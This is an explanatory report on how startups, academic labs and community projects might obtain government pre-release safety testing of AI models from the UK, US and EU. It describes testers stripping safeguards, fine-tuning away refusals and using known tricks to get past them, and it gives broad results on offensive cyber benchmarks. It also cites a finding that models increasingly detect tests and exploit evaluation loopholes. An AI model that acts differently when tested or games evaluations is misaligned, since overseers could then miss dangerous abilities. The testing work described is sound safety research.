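# Access of startups and academic labs to government pre-release testing of AI models

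## What is government pre-release testing, and what can it give a small developer?

Government pre-release testing is the evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by a public body before the developer releases it to the public. The testers look mostly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or at giving advice on biological weapons. They also test the model's safeguards, which are the developer's measures to stop it from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering what users send and receive. An institute in the United Kingdom and another in the United States do this work by agreement with developers. The European Union has an office with the legal power to evaluate models.

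The publicly known agreements are mostly with a few large companies. Far less is on record about small developers, meaning startups, academic labs and community projects that release models without a large company's testing staff and budget. Some of them publish open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and the developer cannot recall or patch downloaded copies.

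### The three bodies

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to give governments an empirical picture of how safe the most advanced systems are. Renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, it describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers share models with it voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation would change this. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month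 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI does not seem to want to compel developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), its staff wrote that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for them.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. President Biden established it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's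 primary point of contact in the US government for testing. By autumn 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses CAISI because that name appears in the testing agreements announced that May. Developers take part by choice here too. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) traces the arrangement to voluntary promises that leading companies made under Biden. A covered frontier model, a related American term, is one that the government designates under Executive Order 14409 because its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

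The European Commission created its AI Office on 24 January 2024, a week before the EU's member states approved the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Munch (2024) writes in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* that the Office sits in the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, and is meant both to foster AI in the EU market and to protect the public interest. It supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and is the only one of the three bodies that can test a model against the developer's wishes. Under *Article 92* of the Act (European Commission), the Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance when the documents supplied are insufficient, or to investigate models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose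 models, which carry extra duties.

Until August 2026, the Office could only engage informally with developers (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since 2 August it can compel them to cooperate, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists pre-release evaluation among the new powers, though Article 92 does not require evaluations to happen before release. The article also gives developers no right to request an evaluation. Because the Office starts the process, it is closer to an inspection than to a testing service. The Office first formally used its new powers on 24 August, when it requested information from providers but not access to a model (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

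### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a fairly detailed account of how the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, but it is now out of date. It was published in 2024, when the institute was about a year old and still treated much of the procedure as a pilot. The steps below follow that account, with newer American and European material where it adds something.

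Testing begins with the choice of a model. In 2024 AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, which it identified roughly by the computing power used to train them. The institute admitted that this approach could miss other systems that pose risks. For a small developer, selection may matter more than all the later steps, since a modest model would probably never have been considered.

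The two sides then agree on terms. AISI's account has little on contracts, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes the American agreements, which provide for evaluation before and after release, tests in classified environments and evaluators from other parts of government. A US federal laboratory can also work with an outside organisation under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The testers prepare while the parties settle access. AISI wrote, reviewed and approved its experiments and a draft of the report before it connected to the model, because launch dates often left little time afterwards.

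AISI asked for access to both the model the developer meant to release and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. It also wanted to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It wanted regular conversations with the engineers who knew the model best, and the developer's own test results for comparison. CAISI's practice looks similar, since NIST reports that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards.

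What a tester can do depends on how it reaches the model. With an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's machines while the tester sends requests and reads the replies. The developer controls what the tester can change and may be able to see every question, which is why AISI sought guarantees against logging. A tester who holds the weights can run a private copy, retrain it, remove its refusals and study its internal workings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for an API, source code, weights or the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to turn logging off.

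A small developer could well find it easier to hand over its model's weights than to run a secure service for several weeks, and a group that plans to publish its weights anyway loses little secrecy by sharing them early. This is an inference, and it assumes the institute has the machines to run the model and can keep the weights from leaking.

Once testers have access, they begin elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and computing effort to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, a different setting, some fine-tuning, or software that lets it browse the web and try again. Skipping this work would make a model look safer than it is. Testers can also overstate a model's abilities if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI kept separate sets of tasks for tuning and for testing. It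 wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a determined user might.

The capability tests came in several kinds. The cheapest were automated question sets on subjects such as chemistry or biology, with a second language model marking the answers against a rubric written by experts. For agents, AISI often used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Human specialists also probed the model by hand, which is known as red teaming. In the most expensive design, an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Safeguard tests instead measure how hard it is to get the released version to comply with a request it should refuse.

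AISI arranged its testing in three tiers and moved up a tier only when a result was worrying or surprising. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round, with manual elicitation and some expert probing, took another one to two weeks. The deepest tier could take several weeks. AISI called these tiers its ideal end state, so the durations are better read as targets than as records of actual tests.

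Last, the institute reports to the developer, before release if possible. The useful findings may be specific, such as an attack that gets past a filter. But the developer may not learn everything. AISI wanted to share enough for its results to be trusted without revealing its full methods, and in 2024 it was still working out how to share findings that involved national security.

The developer then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the release, or release the model as it stands, which is why NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements". By contrast, Christoph describes powers under EU law to require mitigation and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent infringement.

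### Why open release makes timing decisive

A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond to a fault found a month after launch by adding a filter, suspending accounts or replacing the model with a corrected one. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains why the developer of an open-weight model has so few of these options. The developer can stop further downloads, which slows the spread, and publish a safer successor in the hope that people switch, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

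The safeguards on those copies are also weak. A user can easily disable a filter that ships alongside the weights. Training that suppresses harmful abilities is little better, since AISI's researchers report that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods in minutes. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests at release therefore reveals little about how it will behave after someone modifies it. AISI recommends that, before the developer releases the model, auditors with full access fine-tune it as a malicious user would and measure the worst result.

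Timing also matters because a developer can filter data only before training on it. Working with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, AISI found that removing harmful material from the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. If the test takes place in the last week before release, the best remedy is to train again, and a small group may have used up its computing budget by then. It could still release in stages or keep the weights private. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one. This would suit open-weight developers, though it was unclear how closely a proxy must resemble the final model.

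Some open models are capable enough for pre-release testing to matter. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both are among the strongest open models, so the finding does not apply to the typical release from a university lab.

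### What small developers lack, and what a government test adds

To meet AISI's list of needs, a developer must have available engineers, a spare version of the model, internal test results and a secure way to host outsiders. No comparable account describes how well small developers meet these needs, so what follows is inferred from how such groups usually work.

A startup can sign a contract as a company, but it tends to be short of people. The engineers who would answer a tester's questions are the same ones trying to ship the product, and a wait of several weeks could make it miss a launch or a funding round. An academic lab has less commercial pressure, often has real expertise, and has its university's lawyers. But it may share its computing cluster with other departments, and it rarely has rooms or networks fit for sensitive findings. Community projects are in the hardest position.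 Their volunteers may live in several countries and work on donated computing power, with no organisation to sign an agreement. If they develop in public and post each intermediate version, there may be no time to test before release. EU law anticipates part of this problem, since Article 92 covers providers without legal personality and puts the duty to give access on whoever is authorised to represent them.

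A small developer would mostly gain knowledge that it could not easily hire. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard and who is attempting them, and AISI notes that such risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information. CAISI can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the US government. Testing might give a small lab its first expert opinion on these risks, which a large company with its own biosecurity team would already have.

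The other benefit is independence. A government tester has no product to sell, so outsiders have reason to give its findings more weight than a developer's own claims. Third-party evaluators, which are neither the developer nor a government institute, can offer some of the same independence, though usually without the classified knowledge. Government testers' independence also has limits. According to the Associated Press, two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that findings could be altered or toned down to suit the industry.

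Developers in the UK and the US need no permission from these institutes to release a model, so a completed test is not a licence. A clean result means only that particular testers, with the access and time they had, did not find a serious problem, which falls short of certifying the model as safe. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is "safe". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A small developer may not even be able to show its users a clean result, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

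## Whose models have governments tested before release?

The American and British institutes name only large companies and very well-funded AI labs as testing partners. It is hard to say whether they have tested anyone else's models before release, because both publish totals without listing the models, and both totals may include tests done after release. The EU's AI Office is not known to have tested any models before release.

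### The American agreements

The US institute made its first testing agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said the earlier partnerships had new terms to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but it presumably meant OpenAI and Anthropic. That would make five companies in all, each with ample engineers, lawyers and computing power.

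By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gives this number directly after a sentence about testing before release, assessment after release and other research, so it may cover all three. CAISI could also have evaluated the same model several times, so fewer than 40 models may have been tested before release. NIST did not break the figure down by developer. The five companies release models often enough that they could plausibly account for all the evaluations, but this is a guess.

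CAISI's published work on Chinese models shows some of what its partners provide. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from the Beijing company Z.ai with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's testers ran all three American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

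### The British record

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of Britain's AI Security Institute. By May 2024 the institute had reported testing one frontier model before deployment, which it did not name. The results it published that month came from separate tests of models that were already public.

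The evidence of actual early access, rather than a promise to collaborate, is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies gave it in-depth access to their models, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CAISI took part in the same work, which aimed to find and fix weaknesses in the safeguards. AISI does not say how much of the work came before a release.

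There is less evidence on Google. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, includes Google's Gemini among the models in which AISI found major safety gaps, but does not give the timing of those tests. For Meta, these accounts record only the 2023 promise.

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since AISI could have had the model before then. The dispute of September 2026 showed that even AISI's access to Anthropic's models is not guaranteed.

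In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that it had carried out extensive research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), a news summary from the day of publication, 18 December, described this as more than 30 models tested. In an appendix, the institute explains that developers gave it API access to particular versions of their models, ahead of public release "in some cases", so the total is not a count of pre-release tests. For some models from before 2025, it tested a later version than the one the developer first launched. The institute deliberately leaves out the names of models and companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the systems it had access to before release, or whether a small developer made any of them.

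The British and American totals can't be added together because AISI counts systems while CAISI counts evaluations. The two have also probably tested some of the same models, since both work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Looking for a small developer

Reflection AI, a New York startup that builds open models, looks like a good candidate for an exception. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024, and it has unusually good connections in Washington. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company entered partnerships to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War. A company with those partnerships would presumably know how to reach CAISI.

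Reflection unveiled Beam, its first model, on 5 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a day later that the model was still in final red-teaming and evaluation, and that selected users could get early access through a waitlist. The company planned to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights, and to release the safety tests it had built for its own use. On 16 October it put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also supplied tools for measuring how a user's changes affect the model's safeguards, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026).

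A search found no government test of Beam before its release. Forlini, Pogorelec and Deutscher do not mention one, although Pogorelec describes the company's own testing. This is fairly weak evidence that none took place, because a government customer could have tested the model without announcing it, and a mention of such a test would be more likely to appear in the company's technical report than in the press.

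Beam is also weak evidence about small developers in general. Laskin put Reflection's value at $25 billion in April, and Forlini reports that the company later signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for computing power. Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for one four-week stage of Beam's training. It is a startup by age, but it probably has far more money for testing than any university lab or volunteer project. If CAISI did not test Beam, lack of money is unlikely to have been the reason.

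The search for cases covered only Reflection, so it leaves open whether a government has tested unreleased models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, the American groups Arcee AI, Nous Research, Ai2 and EleutherAI, or the Swiss Apertus project. NIST named none of them as a partner in May, but because neither institute lists the models counted in its total, either total could include a model from one of these developers. EleutherAI worked with AISI on filtering training data, but that was joint research, not pre-release testing.

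*White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing in August 2026 to bring powerful open-weight models into its voluntary pre-release cybersecurity testing. This hints that open-weight developers had mostly been outside the American arrangement.

### Tests that need no permission

Governments test open-weight models, usually after release, when an institute can download the weights without the developer's help.

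CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, by taking the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API. It checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks. For mathematics problems it used a prompt from Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A partner company's engineers would give testers this kind of advice directly. Z.ai's documentation was enough for CAISI, but a small project with poor documentation might not get as fair a test.

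GLM-5.2 was one of a series of Chinese models that CAISI has tested in this way. The series began in 2025 with several models from DeepSeek, and NIST announced that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, according to CAISI (2026). Three other tests show how the timing and results have varied:

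| Model and developer | Release | Test | A main cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | CAISI tested it in November and published on 12 December | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | CAISI's report bears the date 8 July | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Hosted version on 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | CAISI and AISI published jointly on 23 July | 32% on ExploitBench, with no complete takeover in 41 tasks |

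Cybench and ExploitBench both measure hacking skill. ExploitBench gives the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage, from crashing the program to being able to run any code on the target.

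CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on software engineering, science, mathematics, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, as well as hacking. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about four months old.

The safeguard results show what a developer could learn from such a test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building attacks step by step without any stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber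 skills, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's findings were new at least to outsiders, but they would have been more useful to Z.ai before 16 June.

### The case of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 appears to be the latest of these government tests, and it is the closest in this record to a pre-release test of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

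The institutes ran two main tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had reported for it earlier that month. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in an average of 20.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. They noted that the simulation is easier than real life in some respects, since nobody defends the network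 and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The early tests were limited by the way Moonshot hosted the model. The institutes could run only a selection of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They called the results preliminary. CAISI could download the weights of GLM-5.2 and examined it far more broadly. It seems that without the developer's cooperation, an institute can test an open model early or thoroughly, but will struggle to do both.

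The Kimi K3 case may still interest small developers who can afford to host a model for a while before publishing its weights. Hosting it first gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. But no institute is obliged to test such a model, and the one that examined Kimi K3 probably did so quickly because it was one of the strongest open-weight models.

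### What governments gain from a late test

After an open release, a government mainly wants to know what anyone can now do with the model. It can share the answer with network defenders and estimate how soon models as capable as today's best closed ones will be free to download. The AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its trends report. The four-month figure comes from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines scores on eight benchmarks. The eight-month figure, which AISI treats as an upper bound, comes from tests by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of how long a task a model can complete. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers that trail the leaders may train harder for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may be weaker at long tasks.

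Those gap figures come entirely from other organisations' data. The report's open-model section includes no results from AISI's own tests of named open models, and it does not indicate that any developer asked for such tests. AISI later compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models. It has also used open weights for other research. For its work on political persuasion, it trained open models itself, which it could do without asking anyone.

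CAISI's choice of questions also reflects what the US government wants to know about a rival. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points, which was about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It also compared the model's downloads in its first month with those of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the benchmark scores wrong, but a comparison of downloads would be of little use to a university lab that wants to know whether its biology model is safe to publish.

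The tested companies are not small either. Z.ai, for example, had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. CAISI seems to choose open models because they are near the frontier and come from China, and most releases by small Western developers meet neither criterion. So a government probably won't test a small developer's model just because its weights are public.

Partner companies also discuss findings with the government testers, which Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, apparently did not. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies respond to its findings: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". CAISI based its assessment of GLM-5.2 on its own tests and on what Z.ai had already published. Z.ai could read the public result and use it for its next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, but the result came too late for the copies of GLM-5.2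 already in circulation. CAISI treated its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it had tried to get past the refusals with prompts alone.

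## How can a small developer seek testing in the United States?

A small developer in the United States can ask the government to test an unreleased model, but no agency has published a procedure for this. CAISI runs the tests that would help most, but its named partners are all large companies. Executive Order 14409 created a separate review for models with strong hacking skills, under rules that the White House keeps secret. Two other NIST programmes invite small organisations, but neither checks whether a model is dangerous.

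| Route | Who may use it | How to apply | What the government tests | Is it pre-release safety testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with CAISI | Private developers, with no published size limit | No published procedure | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Any developer under the order's text, but only makers of top closed models according to press reports | Through an unpublished framework | Cyber abilities | Yes, for cyber risks only |
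| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations with something to contribute | Letter of interest | Nothing, since members do joint research | No |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Anyone who accepts the participation agreement | Email to NIST | Accuracy at analysing images | No |

### Asking CAISI directly

A developer with an unreleased model would naturally start with CAISI, industry's designated point of contact for testing. According to the centre's main web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with private developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

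That NIST page lists no eligibility rules, such as a minimum size, revenue or computing power. It also has no application form for testing and gives no waiting time. The only contact heading is for media inquiries. A startup that writes in and hears nothing can't tell whether CAISI turned it down or never read the message.

CAISI has a public form, but it isn't for requesting testing. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, invites people to register for federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits. CAISI was looking for software engineers, cyber experts and biologists, among others. The page's only mention of pre-release testing is that leading AI companies voluntarily bring their most capable models to CAISI. This describes the current partners and doesn't bar other developers, but it suggests that CAISI was not expecting small developers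 to apply.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that NIST's first two agreements did not include all frontier AI companies. The agreements covered "major new models", which would probably exclude most of what a small lab releases.

A small organisation can also reach CAISI by offering something CAISI's researchers need. In March 2026 NIST announced a research collaboration with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data its owners don't want to hand over. The partners planned to use this software, including a tool called PySyft, for evaluations that protect the secrets of both AI developers and data owners. CAISI did not agree to test an OpenMined model. This is only one case, but it fits the interest form, which treats non-profits as possible collaborators rather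 than customers for a test.

It is also unclear whether university labs are eligible. CAISI's page refers to agreements with "private sector" developers, which would seem to leave out a lab at a state university. The wording may just be loose, since NIST signs research agreements with many kinds of organisation, and a lab would lose little by asking. If CAISI agreed to terms like those it gives its large partners, the lab would get a real pre-release safety test.

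### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending computer systems against attack. Section 3, on new models, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review.

The review begins with a classified benchmarking process that tests how well a model can hack. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the process and choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own result.

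The director of the NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, then decides whether a particular model is over the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST had a consulting role in designing the system, but the order does not name it among those consulted on each designation. CAISI, which is part of NIST, may therefore be unable to tell a developer whether its model is covered.

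The order calls for a framework, voluntary at every step, under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

A small developer that asks might get some kind of cyber test even if its model falls well below the threshold, because the government would have to measure the model's hacking skills, at least roughly, to answer properly. This is an inference from the order's text, and officials could just as easily dismiss a modest model after reading a description of it. They could also ignore the request, because section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

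The order also bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute new models, so a university can post its weights without consulting the NSA. Although this review is voluntary, the provision doesn't limit powers that the government may have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A small lab is unlikely to face anything similar.

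Section 3 does not limit the review to large companies or closed models. The order defines "covered frontier model" only by reference to the secret threshold, so a developer can't check its own test scores against it. To find out whether its model is covered, a developer has to ask the government, and the White House has not published the framework that explains how to do so.

### The unpublished framework

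The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported two days later that Anthropic was invited to a White House meeting about the tests. OpenAI and Google were reportedly invited too. The official who confirmed that the tests were ready did not say how the government would report results or what it would measure.

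Staff from the invited companies went through the framework at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. Staff from Nvidia, a chipmaker and leading American developer of open-weight models, also took part. The government therefore heard from at least one company that publishes weights, but a company of Nvidia's size has little in common with a startup or a volunteer project.

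Everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings, whose account Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the same day. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Many companies with less advanced systems appeared likely to be left out. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the reviewing, with no single office in charge, so an outsider wouldn't know whom to contact.

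If that account is accurate, the framework is much narrower than the order. A startup with a closed model could qualify only if the model was among the best in the world, and an open-weight developer could not qualify at all. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios adds that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Open-weight developers might welcome the exemption, but it also denies them a cyber test before release, the only time when the results could change what they publish.

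The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, wrote on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models. The change PYMNTS reported a week later would apply only to open models with frontier-level capabilities. It would help the makers of the strongest open models, but would probably change nothing for a university or community project whose models are far from the frontier.

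These questions are hard to settle because the framework is secret. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) relays their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what is in the framework. She also cites a Semafor report that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of the August conversations.

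Their complaint is strongest for a well-funded startup close to the frontier. It may need to plan a launch around a government review, while its larger rivals know how long the review takes and what it involves. A developer with a modest model loses less because the framework probably wouldn't cover that model, though the developer can't confirm this.

Defenders of the secrecy point to national security and a framework that is still changing. Some people in the industry told Mitchell that even the companies at the meeting received little guidance. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons for classifying the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction seems right, because publishing the test questions could help a developer train for them or show an attacker what worries the NSA, but it's hard to see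 what harm publishing an email address and a list of who may apply would do.

Attempts to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act have so far failed. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request in August, arguing that such a final agency decision is a public record. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued and reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group, and the administration declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

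### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on how companies police themselves. The accord offers no government testing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. No startup, university or community project is on the list. Microsoft isn't on it either, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

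The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have independent external auditors check that the controls work, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protections against unintended access to systems. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this or had promised to.

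An audit of this kind checks whether a company follows sound procedures, while a CAISI test examines what a particular model can do. A startup could adopt the same steps without signing anything, if it could pay an auditor, but a volunteer project has no board from which to form a committee. Taking these steps would not make government testing more likely for either one.

The accord might matter more later, because its text suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. On 4 October he announced a new body, formed after the meeting with the largest companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. This may be the planned committee. Neither announcement included an offer of testing for small developers.

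### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST founded its consortium in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 member organisations. In May 2026 it dropped "Safety" from the name, widened the group's goals to include innovation and adoption, and called for new members.

Unlike CAISI, the consortium has a written procedure for applicants. NIST opens the consortium to any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants send a letter of interest through a web form, by email or on paper, describing their intended role, their expertise and what they would contribute. NIST estimates the form takes about five minutes. Successful applicants then sign a CRADA, the federal contract for joint research. Organisations legally barred from signing one may be able to join under a different agreement.

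NIST selects complete letters first come, first served, and expects to review new applicants about twice a year, so a lab whose letter just missed a review could wait roughly six months for the next one. The first review was due to begin in June 2026. NIST also asks applicants for their organisation's registered name and a principal investigator, which is easy for a university but difficult for an unregistered group of volunteers.

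Members work in six task groups. Their work includes drafting standards for testing, building tools for assessing risks, studying gaps in evaluation methods and writing templates for documenting models. One task group restarts the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Its members share what they learn about measuring AI systems in those fields, which could help a lab that has never assessed such risks.

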